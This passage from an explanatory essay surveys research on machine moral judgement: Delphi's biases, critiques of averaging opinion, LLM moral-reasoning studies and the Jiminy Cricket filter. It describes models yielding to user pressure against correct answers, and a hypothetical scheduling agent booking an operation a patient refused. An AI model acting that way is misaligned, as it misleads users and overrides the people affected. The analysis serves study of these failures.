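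To look for prejudice more systematically, the team combined each of 38 statements of rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with each of 213 social groups, producing 8,094 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". The team assumed that every group has every right and counted any disagreement as bias. Delphi got 1.3% of the sentences wrong, or about 105. The errors were concentrated in sentences about poor, homeless and lower-class people and people from places such as North Korea and the Middle East. Delphi made no errors about gender or sexual orientation, but it made a few about rich people and beautiful people.

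The figure is hard to interpret because the sentences are ambiguous. "People from North Korea have the right of freedom of opinion" could be a moral claim or a false claim about what North Korea allows. When the team changed the wording to "should have the right", the error rate fell to 0.2%, which suggests that Delphi made many of the original errors by reporting that people are denied these rights. This ambiguity doesn't explain the remaining errors, some of which are about homeless people.

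Delphi judged some cultures' customs correctly and others incorrectly. It classed greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France, rude in Vietnam and okay in Qatar, and the team counted only the Qatar answer as a mistake. It also classed eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean.

### Two repairs

For the first repair, called Delphi+, the team picked 78,131 hard cases from the queries visitors had typed into the public website. Many were about race, gender or other social identities. At least three crowdworkers checked Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. This produced about 200,000 new training pairs.

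Delphi+ made errors on 0.7% of the human-rights sentences, compared with 1.3% for Delphi, and did about as well as Delphi on the Norm Bank. For social and economic groups, where Delphi had done worst, errors fell from 30 to 10 out of 494 sentences. The labels still came from crowdworkers, but the researchers brought in their own values by choosing the topics, which is why they describe Delphi+ as a step towards guidance from principles.

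The second repair, Delphi-Hybrid, adds written rules. To judge "mass genocide for greater good", the program splits the phrase into parts ("mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good"), uses GPT-3 to paraphrase it, and gets Delphi's verdict on each version and each part. Another model lists likely causes and effects of the action. The program searches this list for morally important terms and applies ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive".

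The result is a collection of judgements that may contradict each other. The program decides which to keep by maximizing

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ

Each xᵢ is 1 if the program keeps judgement i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ is the weight of that judgement. The second sum runs over pairs of judgements that contradict each other. For each pair, xᵢⱼ can be 1 only if the program drops at least one of the two. The total therefore rises when the program keeps judgements and when it breaks up contradictions. The final answer is the majority vote among the judgements it has kept.

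Delphi's verdict on the whole phrase has a weight of 3, while its verdicts on the parts and the results of Gert's rules have a weight of 1 each. Dropping the verdict on the whole phrase loses 3 points and gains 1 for each contradiction removed, so it raises the score only if that verdict contradicts more than three of the other judgements the program is keeping. In the genocide example, Delphi's verdict on the whole phrase was neutral, but its verdict on "mass genocide" and the results of several rules were negative, as was the final verdict.

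The hybrid's accuracy was 3.7% higher than Delphi's on difficult, morally charged queries from the website, but 2.0% lower on ordinary Norm Bank cases. The larger benefit may be that a person can look at the collection of judgements, see which ones the program dropped, and change a rule. Yet the correct answer in these tests was still whatever most crowdworkers chose, and the team chose the weights that worked best on trial cases. The program used Gert's principles to help predict people's judgements, and had no way to use them to find that most people were wrong.

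### Looking for Delphi's principles

A questionnaire might reveal any general principles that Delphi had learned from its training. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) adapted three questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral outlook. They could use Delphi only through its public website, which by then was running an updated version. Because Delphi's answers depended heavily on wording, they wrote several versions of many questions, up to ten each, and combined the answers.

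Delphi's answers ranked personal autonomy above religion or community, and care and fairness above authority, purity and loyalty. They supported the idea that everyone's welfare counts equally, and rejected every suggestion that a greater good can justify harming someone. In surveys, this combination of views is typical of young, educated, liberal Americans, and as far as anyone knows, most of the labellers fit that description.

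The match suggests, but doesn't prove, that the labellers caused the profile. None of the datasets recorded their politics, so Fraser and colleagues relied on general studies of workers on the same platform. The experiment with 1,400 examples also suggests that some of the profile may have come from the text T5 was trained on before it was given any labels.

The profile also failed to predict several of Delphi's verdicts. Delphi's questionnaire answers rejected harm for the greater good, but it classed pulling a switch so that a runaway streetcar would kill one worker instead of five as acceptable. It classed pushing a man off a bridge to save the five as wrong, along with the sacrifice in eight similar dilemmas. People who care mainly about autonomy and harm tend to tolerate acts that are disgusting but hurt nobody, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it. Delphi classed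 the acts in all five such stories as wrong. It did the same for 11 of 16 breaches of convention, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad, which people rated as barely wrong.

People are inconsistent too, and some of these answers are common among them. For example, many people would pull the switch but not push the man. Fraser and colleagues reply by quoting the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques: "An algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy." A program gives the same muddled verdict to everyone who asks, so its inconsistency affects more people than one person's would.

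Delphi's answer to "aborting a baby" changed from "It's murder" in an early version to "It's acceptable" in version 1.0.4. In a 2021 Pew Research Center poll, 59% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases, and 39% wanted it to be illegal in all or most cases. Each of Delphi's answers matched one side's view and gave no indication that Americans were divided.

### Talat and colleagues on averaging moral opinion

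Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that a model like Delphi would be unsafe "at any accuracy".

The Delphi team deliberately mixed moral and social norms in the training data, citing psychologists who deny that there is a sharp line between them. Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is advice about health. It answered "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee while pregnant and also to drinking coffee as a Mormon, although one is a medical matter and the other a religious rule. Mixing the norms may be reasonable for a study of social norms, but a user who sees "it's bad" can't tell whether the act is immoral, impolite or unwise.

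Talat and colleagues object mainly to the averaging. They say that a model which treats the most common answer as the right one turns majority opinion into moral truth. When visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, the average guess came very close. This worked because the ox had a weight, which anyone could check on a scale. Talat and colleagues say that morality has no such scale. In parts of Europe, most people hold prejudices against Roma. A model trained on their labels could learn these prejudices and still score very well on held-out cases.

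The example works even if moral questions have correct answers. Jiang and colleagues mention that averaging many moral judgements could bring people closer to the truth, as it does when a crowd guesses the number of marbles in a jar. But averaging removes errors only when they point in different directions. A shared prejudice pushes everyone's answer the same way, so adding more people makes the wrong answer look more certain.

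Talat and colleagues also point out that societies have often changed their moral views because a minority disagreed. People once routinely defended slavery, and its opponents would have been outliers in any dataset of the time. A model that returns the prevailing verdict leaves no room for such disagreement. It also makes it harder to say who is answerable for the verdict, since a labeller could defend her own judgement, but the model combines thousands of judgements into a new one that no labeller made.

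### Description and use

Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi's outputs describe what people think is right, not what is right. They compare it with the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about their moral views since 1981 and publishes the results without endorsing them. They also deny that conflicting labels make the project incoherent, arguing that moral philosophers nearly always start from conflicting intuitions and try to work out consistent principles from them.

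The point about conflicting intuitions is correct, but it doesn't help Delphi much. Philosophers resolve a conflict by looking for a reason to give up one of the intuitions. Training on the Norm Bank mostly favours whichever answer is more common in similar cases. The team concedes that Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts the way these philosophical methods require.

The descriptive defence is stronger. Talat and colleagues claim that producing moral judgements is always normative, which seems too sweeping. An anthropologist can predict that a village will condemn a marriage without condemning it herself, and a program could do the same. Whether a verdict is descriptive or normative depends on how people present and use it.

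Delphi's answers are less informative than a survey's. The World Values Survey reports how many people in each country gave each answer, while Delphi says "it's wrong" without showing who thinks so or how many disagree. Its crowdworkers weren't a proper sample either, since they were whoever took the job. The team is also inconsistent about the standard for judging Delphi's answers. If Delphi only predicts the judgements of its American labellers, "it's normal" might be an accurate answer about eating with the left hand in India, because many of them would have said the same, but the team counted it as an error. The human-rights test doesn't measure agreement with the labellers either, and the team acknowledges in the preprint that the test applies a prescriptive standard.

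Delphi's website carried a warning that its answers were not advice, and the team opposes relying on Delphi for real decisions. A warning can work when a person reads the verdict and can ignore it, but the team also demonstrated Delphi as a component of other systems, where nobody reads the verdict. In one experiment, a story-writing program proposed five next sentences, Delphi scored the story with each of them, and the program kept the sentence with the best score. Human raters found that the resulting stories showed more care and fairness. In a separate project, some members of the team and other researchers used Delphi to steer characters in a text game away from harmful actions.

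These systems do things because Delphi predicts that people would approve of them. Someone has adopted the rule "do what the labellers would approve of", and that rule is prescriptive even if Delphi's predictions are purely descriptive. The rule may be a good one for a story generator, but it would need a separate defence in each new setting, and accuracy on held-out cases is not such a defence. Fraser and colleagues give an example from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars in which most participants preferred the car to hit overweight people rather than athletes. Even a perfect prediction of this preference would not give an engineer a reason to build it into a car.

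The invented hospital could honestly describe its adviser as the Delphi team describes Delphi, as a system that predicts moral judgements, in this case those of the ethics committee. But the doctor asked whether she may withhold the ventilator. If the hospital expects her to act on the answer, it has already decided that the committee's probable opinion is a good enough basis for her decision.

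## How learned verdicts carry over to new dilemmas

### Eight cases that fit two rules

The hospital's adviser learned from 3,000 rulings, but eight are enough to show why past rulings don't settle a new case. In four, the patient consented to treatment, her family agreed, and the committee ruled "permissible". In the other four, the patient refused, her family objected, and the committee ruled "impermissible".

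All eight cases fit the rule that treatment is permissible if the patient consents, but they fit equally well the rule that it is permissible if the family agrees. The committee may have had only the patient's consent in mind. In a ninth case, a patient refuses an operation that her family wants. The operation is impermissible under the consent rule and permissible under the family rule, and the eight cases give no reason to prefer either.

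The arithmetic of the toy adviser shows how a model would get its answer. Suppose it has two inputs, one for the patient's refusal (x_p) and one for the family's objection (x_f), each set to 1 for yes and −1 for no. The probability of "impermissible" is then

p = σ(w_p x_p + w_f x_f)

where w_p and w_f are the two weights. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its input. Since the two inputs are equal in all eight cases, every step changes both weights by the same amount. Training can therefore raise their sum, but their difference stays exactly what it was before the first case. In the ninth case x_p is 1 and x_f is −1, so the verdict depends only on that difference, and the eight rulings have no influence on it at all.

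If the weights start at 0.3 for the patient and 0.1 for the family, and training adds 2 to each, the model gives "impermissible" a probability of 0.99 when patient and family both say no, and 0.55 in the ninth case. If the starting weights were swapped, the model would still give 0.99 for the familiar cases but 0.45 for the ninth, so the screen would show "permissible".

A small model often starts with random weights, whereas a language model has already been trained on a large amount of text before it is trained on labelled cases. Much of what people write about medicine supports the right to refuse treatment, so a language model would probably favour the consent rule. The wording of the case also matters, because a language model receives a written summary instead of two numbers. A summary with three sentences about the daughters' pleading and only a passing mention of the refusal could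 reverse the verdict.

Real cases have many more than two features. A form with 20 yes-or-no questions allows 1,048,576 combinations of answers, and 3,000 rulings cover less than 0.3% of them. For every combination without a ruling, some rules that fit all the rulings classify it as "permissible" and others as "impermissible".

A held-out test can't reveal the problem, because the test cases come from the same files as the training cases. If patient and family agree in every file, a model that follows either one scores 100%. If they disagree in one file out of a hundred, a model that follows the family still scores about 99%, and all its mistakes let relatives overrule a patient. METHAD's designers caught a similar fault only because they already knew what the verdict on refusals should be.

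The ventilator case has the same structure. In the committee's files, a signed refusal was the best available evidence of what a silent patient wanted, so "follow the signed statement" and "follow the patient's present wishes" led to the same rulings. With the brain implant, the two rules lead to different rulings. The adviser's verdict of "permissible" fits the rule about signed statements, but it is not evidence that the committee would have preferred that rule.

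### Moral features buried in detail

Large language models draw on far more information than the toy adviser, so only experiments can show how they handle unfamiliar cases. Most published evaluations don't test this. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 evaluations from 2020 to 2025 and found that 66 used fixed sets of cases, which may have been in newer models' training data. Only three tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information. All but one gave the model scenarios in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Delphi's 259 test situations were also like this. For example, "killing a bear to save a child" contains the deciding fact and almost nothing else.

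*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models from 2024 and early 2025 with people, first on the usual kind of scenario and then on messier ones. Each model listed a scenario's morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and identified what further information would help. Members of the public did the same. Others then compared answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of these five points.

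The first experiment used 12 published scenarios and 590 assessors. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five points, and four of the six models were better at identifying the relevant features. For the second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 scenarios from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded language and recruited 586 new assessors. In the longer 2025 version of the paper, Kilov and colleagues say they also deliberately included morally irrelevant information.

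The researchers analysed the choices with the Bradley–Terry formula from the section on training. Converting their estimates back into probabilities gives the chance that an assessor would prefer a model's list of features to the lay person's:

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
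| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from outperforming the lay people to doing worse than them, while GPT-4o and o1 now performed about as well as them. Claude and Gemini were also worse than people at weighting the features. The models did not differ significantly from people in explaining why a feature mattered or in reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better at noticing missing information. The models had difficulty mainly at the start, when they had to decide which facts deserved attention.

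These differences are modest, and their cause is uncertain because the new scenarios differed from the old ones in at least three ways: they lacked moral vocabulary, they contained distracting details, and the models couldn't have read them before. The comparison with humans was also somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers picked the best human answer to each scenario but took each model's first one.

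Professional philosophers took part in the second experiment and did no better than the lay people. Perhaps lay people are as good as philosophers at everyday dilemmas. But the assessors were also lay people, and may have preferred answers that resembled what they would have written themselves. In that case, the scores partly measure how familiar the answers seemed.

### A more optimistic result with newer models

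*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, from June 2026, gives a much more favourable account of LLMs' moral reasoning. Seth Lazar, one of its two authors, also co-wrote the study of buried features. The paper responds to a different set of sceptical results, from the benchmark MoReBench, which Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) present as a test of moral reasoning rather than of verdicts. A model writes an analysis of a dilemma, and another AI model checks it against criteria written by philosophers. Strong models met only about 60–75% of the criteria.

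*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* attributes much of this shortfall to the test. When models wrote lists of criteria, as the philosophers had, the lists covered far more of the philosophers' points than the models' essays did. Coverage rose from 71% to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 68% to 88% for GPT-5.4, and from 54% to 86% for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model. The models could evidently identify many considerations that they left out of their essays, and mentioning every consideration doesn't necessarily make an essay good.

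The philosophers' criteria were also often too specific. Under MoReBench's instructions, most good answers should meet each criterion, but GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the criteria failed this requirement and rewrote those. With the new wording, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0%, barely below Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.2%. Even small models may be able to identify the moral considerations in these cases, or the rewritten test may be too easy to separate good models from mediocre ones, or both.

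This result is consistent with the one about buried features. The MoReBench dilemmas are carefully prepared, and a long list of criteria will cover most of the philosophers' points whether or not the model can identify which ones matter. Including irrelevant points doesn't lower the coverage score. MoReBench acknowledges that a model could write good criteria and still fail in messier settings where it has to find the morally important facts.

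It also relies on AI judges, which is hard to avoid with thousands of answers. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) calls this a "bootstrapping problem", because before a model can assess whether others notice what matters morally, somebody has to establish that it notices these things itself. The paper proposes checking whether a model keeps picking out the same moral features when only irrelevant details change. But a model can pass this check and still be wrong, as a hospital adviser would if it always followed the family's wishes.

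It is unclear whether newer models still show the gap that Kilov and colleagues found. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both from 2026, were given a different test, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the buried-features experiment on models of their generation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are now well behind the best systems, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best systems can do.

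### Irrelevant moods

Psychologists have reported that people help strangers more readily when they smell cinnamon rolls and less readily near a noisy lawnmower, though critics dispute such experiments. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, looked for a similar effect in language models. They collected 30 short texts and 30 images with a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant mood. For example, a model might read about a foul smell and then, later in the same prompt, have to choose between helping a hit-and-run victim and ignoring them.

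In their tests with texts, the researchers used three small models, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, and the larger GPT-4.1 from 2025. When one option was clearly right, unpleasant texts lowered Llama's probability of choosing it by an average of 30 percentage points. On 500 situations from the Norm Bank, Delphi's training collection, unpleasant texts raised Gemma's probability of answering "It's wrong" by 48 points.

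The mood of the text explains only part of the 30-point drop on the easy cases. An unpleasant text lowered the probability of the right choice by at most nine points more than a neutral text did, so much of the drop came from adding irrelevant text, whatever its mood. Gemma's verdicts on the Norm Bank did depend on mood, with a gap of 53 points between unpleasant and neutral texts.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and made two of the small models more sensitive to it. Letting Qwen3 4B reason before answering didn't help much either. In one case, its reasoning included "maybe the user is in a bad mood". Shaw and colleagues suggest that the model was predicting what a person in that situation would probably do, rather than judging what the person should do. Models trained to predict text have had the most practice at that kind of prediction.

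The effects were consistently smaller for GPT-4.1, and within model families, larger models were often less sensitive. The results are therefore a reason for caution about small models, which a hospital might well choose because they are cheap and can run on its own computers. They are much weaker evidence about the best models.

### Narrators and question formats

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used larger models and longer stories. They took 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum that also supplied stories for the ETHICS benchmark, all from early 2025, and had another AI model rewrite each one in 11 ways without changing the central conflict. Four models then decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or that they needed more information. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed. The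 first column is for unchanged stories that the researchers submitted three times.

| Model | No change | Trivial edits | New viewpoint | Explanation before verdict | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4% | 7% | 17% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6% | 7% | 23% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13% | 8% | 27% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10% | 8% | 30% | 30% | 21% |

Trivial edits, such as changing the weather or deleting a sentence, made little more difference than asking the same question again. This is an improvement on Delphi, whose verdict on drum practice changed between 12:15 and 12:30. Retelling the story from another viewpoint, such as the third person, changed about a quarter of the verdicts. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a first-person confession can show remorse that a neutral summary loses. The researchers acknowledge that viewpoint may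 carry some moral information.

The verdict changes in the last two columns are harder to excuse, because neither change to the prompt added information about the case. In one, the model had to explain its verdict before giving it instead of afterwards. In the other, the researchers moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers put their standing instructions to a chatbot. Moving the instructions altered 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts. Both columns use only 100 stories per model, so the figures are rough.

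When the researchers supplied the story without instructions, the models mostly gave sympathetic practical advice, and the share of answers that put the narrator alone at fault fell from 38% to 9%. A second AI model sorted these free-form replies into verdicts. Human checkers who did the same sorting agreed with each other on only 66% of replies, but on 89% when they only had to say whether the reply blamed the narrator. Even allowing for sorting errors, the harsh moral judgments seen in many benchmarks seem to result partly from asking for a verdict.

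In one story, a man questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink tea, because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. The new sentence adds information about his attitude but not about what he did to his girlfriend.

Models designed to reason at length were not much steadier. Four of them, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19% of their verdicts across formats. In their written reasoning, they rechecked more on the stories where their verdicts changed most, which suggests that they detected the difficulty but did not resolve it.

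The instability was greatest in ambiguous cases. Rewriting the story changed 54% of the verdicts that found no one at fault, but only 9% of those that blamed the other party. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that, on a collection of real dilemmas, models matched human judgements where people agreed but failed to reproduce the range of opinion where people disagreed. The models also appealed to a narrower set of values than people did, and prompting them to consider more values reduced the gap substantially. A benchmark that leaves out disputed cases, as ETHICS does, would not reveal the instability or the failure to reproduce disagreement.

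The hospital's adviser uses its own format: a third-person summary and a screen with two words. If it behaves like these models, redesigning the form could change some of its verdicts even if the patients and the committee's standards stayed the same.

### Pressure from the user

If a doctor argued back, an ideal adviser would give way when she was right but not when she was wrong. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, measured this with nine models, the strongest being GPT-4o from 2024. They turned questions from ETHICS and two tests of factual knowledge into choices between A and B, and added a remark that experts, or most people, favoured one of the answers, without giving a reason.

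Their measure divides the rate at which models correct wrong answers under helpful pressure by the rate at which they abandon right answers under misleading pressure:

A = beneficial compliance rate / harmful compliance rate

A is the rate at which a model corrects its wrong answers divided by the rate at which it abandons its right ones, so a value above 1 means that the model is more easily corrected than misled. On factual questions, GPT-4o corrected 20.9% of its wrong answers and abandoned 6.4% of its right ones, giving an A of about 3.3. On moral questions the rates were 15.3% and 13.1%, and A was about 1.2. Across the nine models, A averaged 1.58 for facts and 1.04 for morality. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models do not distinguish moral pressure towards a right answer from moral pressure towards a wrong one.

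Their own data give a reason to doubt this. Before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the labels 50.3% of the time on average, about as often as guessing would. A model that can't tell which answer is labelled "right" can't tell helpful pressure from misleading pressure either, so we should expect a value near 1. The low starting score is also suspicious, because RoBERTa-large, a far smaller model, scored 90% on the ordinary commonsense cases in ETHICS in 2020 after training on that part of the benchmark. GPT-4o's 48.6% may therefore reflect how the researchers converted the questions into two options.

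There is still evidence that some models give way very easily. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68% of its correct moral answers when pressured toward the wrong ones. Asking models to reason first made them more compliant on average, and the remark about experts usually influenced their reasoning as well as their final answer. Telling the models to judge independently cut harmful compliance from 37% to 16%, but it cut beneficial compliance by almost as much.

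*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) plausibly links the tendency to please users to training that rewards responses for matching what users already believe. When people compare two answers, the one that agrees with them has an advantage whether or not it is right.

### The *Nature* roadmap

In February 2026 Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and eight co-authors, including Joshua May, published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. They argue that researchers should test for moral competence as well as moral performance, because competence would be better evidence of how a model will behave in future and a better basis for public trust. The paper identifies three obstacles.

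*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the facsimile problem as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. That data includes most of the moral puzzles that philosophers and psychologists have published, along with discussions of their answers. A good answer to the trolley problem could therefore come from reasoning or from memory, and would look the same either way.

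The remedy is to write cases that no model has read and, where possible, to make the familiar-sounding answer the wrong one. In the UAB Reporter, May mentions one example from the paper, about artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Few people have written about anything so odd, so a model has little to copy from. But once researchers publish new cases, developers train the next models on them, so researchers would have to keep some cases secret or keep writing new ones.

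Another obstacle is moral multidimensionality. Many considerations, moral and non-moral, affect whether an act is right, and they affect each other. In May's example of the husband's lie, the surprise party affects whether the lie is wrong, but the weekday doesn't. The authors propose building questions from replaceable parts, some morally relevant and some not, and checking whether a model's verdict changes only when it should.

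This kind of test can distinguish between the two rules that fitted eight cases. The hospital could write one case in four versions, covering every combination of the patient's consent or refusal and the family's agreement or objection. Setting each version on two different weekdays would make eight. If the verdict changed only with the patient's answer, the adviser would be following the consent rule, at least in that case. If it changed only with the family's view, the adviser would be following the family rule there.

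The hospital can't run the test unless someone first decides which parts of a case are morally relevant, and that is a moral judgement. It is easy to make about the day of the week and harder to make about the family's wishes, which might reasonably count for something when the patient's own are unclear. The test also covers only the parts that somebody thought to vary. Before the brain implant existed, nobody would have written versions in which a device reports the patient's answer.

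The roadmap also recommends asking each question in several wordings and formats. It cites work in which models gave different, even opposite, answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's format experiments, published a month after the roadmap, are close to what it recommends.

The remaining obstacle is pluralism. Moral standards vary between cultures and areas of life, so a model used worldwide can't pass by matching one group's answers. The authors suggest that this may require a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* instead describes the problem as models' tendency to answer from several incompatible moral standpoints. The first description calls for a test of whether a model recognises reasonable disagreement among people, and the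 second for a test of whether the model contradicts itself.

In their abstract, Haas and colleagues call for both adversarial and confirmatory evaluations. Adversarial evaluations, such as the half-brother case, are designed to make a model fail. Passing many of them would rule out crude imitation, but a sceptic could always say that the model had learned to imitate better. Confirmatory evaluations therefore test for positive signs of competence. Results from several kinds of test could make competence the best explanation, much as a teacher becomes convinced that a pupil understands fractions after seeing her solve many kinds of problem.

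### Moral features inside the models

Guarini could examine the 24 hidden units of his network and work out which phrases pushed a verdict in which direction. Researchers can now do something similar with language models whose weights are public. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it updates from layer to layer. If the model distinguishes cruelty from betrayal, the difference should appear in those numbers.

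In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied three small models trained on general text but not as chatbots. The study used 240 pairs of sentences, each pairing a moral sentence with a similar neutral one. The moral sentences covered the six categories of Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each category, a simple classifier learned the direction in the hidden state that best separated the moral sentences from the neutral ones.

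The cosine of the angle between two such directions measures how closely related they are. It is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosines would be close to 1 if the models had only a general signal for moral topics, and close to 0 if they represented the six categories as unrelated. The average was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. So the models' representations of the six categories are distinct but related.

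They were also 94% accurate at separating dilemmas between two categories, such as a nurse who breaks a rule to relieve a dying patient's pain, from similar neutral sentences. The direction for each dilemma overlapped partly with the directions for its two categories. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the models represent the moral tension itself. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a classifier can find information in a model's hidden state that the model never uses to produce an answer. The paper also leaves open the possibility that the shared part of the six directions reflects emotional intensity rather than morality.

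Researchers have to interfere with a model to find out what it uses. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) did this to 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, each with 1 to 14 billion weights. One of their example prompts, "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", raises a moral question, calls for a verdict on what somebody did, and includes the word "morally". A component that affects the answer might be responding to any of the three.

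They therefore wrote pairs of phrases that differed in only a few words, such as comforting a crying child and mocking a crying child. In some pairs the difference was moral. In others it concerned prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, and a third group did not concern anyone's conduct. Five people rated the pairs without knowing the expected results, and 227 pairs met the standard. The models received each pair with and without the word "morally".

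The researchers had already identified ten attention heads in each model that affected its moral answers. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers copied a head's output from one version of a pair into the other and measured how far the answer moved. If the ten heads were specific to moral judgement, they would account for a larger share of the total effect in moral pairs than in pairs about manners or prudence. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it, so the models used the same components for all three kinds of judgement.

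Removing these heads weakened verdicts even when the word "morally" was absent, so they do more than react to that word. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing them reduced the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37–39%, compared with 1–3% for ten heads chosen at random.

Researchers often break a hidden state down into another kind of component, thousands of "features" that each ideally stand for one concept. Liga and colleagues picked out features that were active for moral prompts and inactive for neutral ones, but most of them responded mainly to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt and much less to what the phrase was about. Someone who tested them only on prompts with that ending could easily have concluded that they represented moral concepts.

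The models could still tell moral matters from other kinds. When they completed the phrase "is a matter of", their most likely choice among the five standards matched the human raters' choice 81–92% of the time. The researchers then removed the hidden-state direction associated with moral words from eight of the smaller models. In seven of them, the preference for the better version of a moral pair fell by 2–11%, while the preference in other pairs fell by less or not at all. These models therefore hold information about which cases are moral, but it affects their verdicts only slightly.

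The verdicts seem to come mostly from a general sense of better and worse. Without the word "morally", the ten heads mattered as much for phrases in which something good or bad merely happened to a person as for phrases about someone's conduct. Such a sense would give the right verdict in many everyday cases, since wrong acts usually hurt somebody. A competent patient's refusal of life-saving treatment would be a harder test, because respecting it is right even though the result may be very bad for her.

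## Whether a system that judges correctly also acts correctly

The hospital's adviser shows a one-word judgment, and a doctor decides what to do. Suppose the hospital also buys a scheduling agent, a program that books operations and orders drugs without anyone approving each step. Its developer trained it to shorten waiting times. If a competent patient has refused an operation, the adviser might label operating "impermissible" with a probability of 0.99, but the agent might book the operation anyway because the two programs are not connected.

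Many agents give each available action a score, Q, that estimates how much reward the action will eventually bring, and take the action with the highest score. A moral verdict on an action is a separate calculation, so more accurate verdicts don't change what the agent does unless someone makes Q depend on them.

Judging and acting are less clearly separate in a large language model, where the same weights produce both its answers about ethics and its actions. Training such a model to label lies "wrong" might well make it lie less. But the loss only measures whether the label matches, so a model that condemns lies when asked but still tells them would score the same as one that also avoids telling them. The training data are consistent with both models, just as the eight hospital cases were consistent with two rules.

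Developers have several ways to bring an agent's actions into line with moral verdicts. They can use a verdict model to block or re-rank actions before the agent takes them, as the story-writing program did with Delphi. They can also train the agent on demonstrations, which are examples of an agent behaving well, or on explanations of why one action is better than another. The verdict model leaves the agent's own preferences unchanged, whereas the training is meant to change them.

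### Jiminy Cricket, a filter for text games

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test of a filter in 25 text adventure games by Infocom. The player reads a description of a scene, types commands and earns points for progress. One game rewards the player for killing a lizard gruesomely, and another gives nothing for helping an old man. On routes that experts wrote for finishing the games, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

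To measure conduct, students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking every place where a player could do something morally significant. They graded bad acts from 1 to 3, with attempted theft at 1, theft at 2 and murder at 3. A player's immorality score is the sum of these grades for acts that harm others. The students marked an act as immoral if any part of it was bad, even if good reasons could outweigh that part. Stealing a key to free a prisoner could therefore still count against the player.

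The artificial player used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to suggest commands, and a second network to estimate Q for each one. The filter was RoBERTa-large, trained on the commonsense part of ETHICS. It received each command as a short sentence, such as "I take the purse", and rated how immoral it was. The program then adjusted the score:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ]

Here c is the situation, a is the command, f(a) is RoBERTa's rating and τ is a threshold. The last term is 1 if the rating exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The researchers set γ to 10, which is large enough to amount to a ban.

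They also tried a milder method, which took half a point off the player's reward for each immoral act during training. To find out how much RoBERTa's mistakes mattered, they repeated both methods with the students' markings instead of RoBERTa's classifications.

| Use of verdicts | Immorality score | Share of available points won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| RoBERTa's verdicts, as a penalty | 2.15 | 3.68% |
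| RoBERTa's verdicts, as a ban | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Students' markings, as a penalty | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Students' markings, as a ban | 0.13 | 3.52% |

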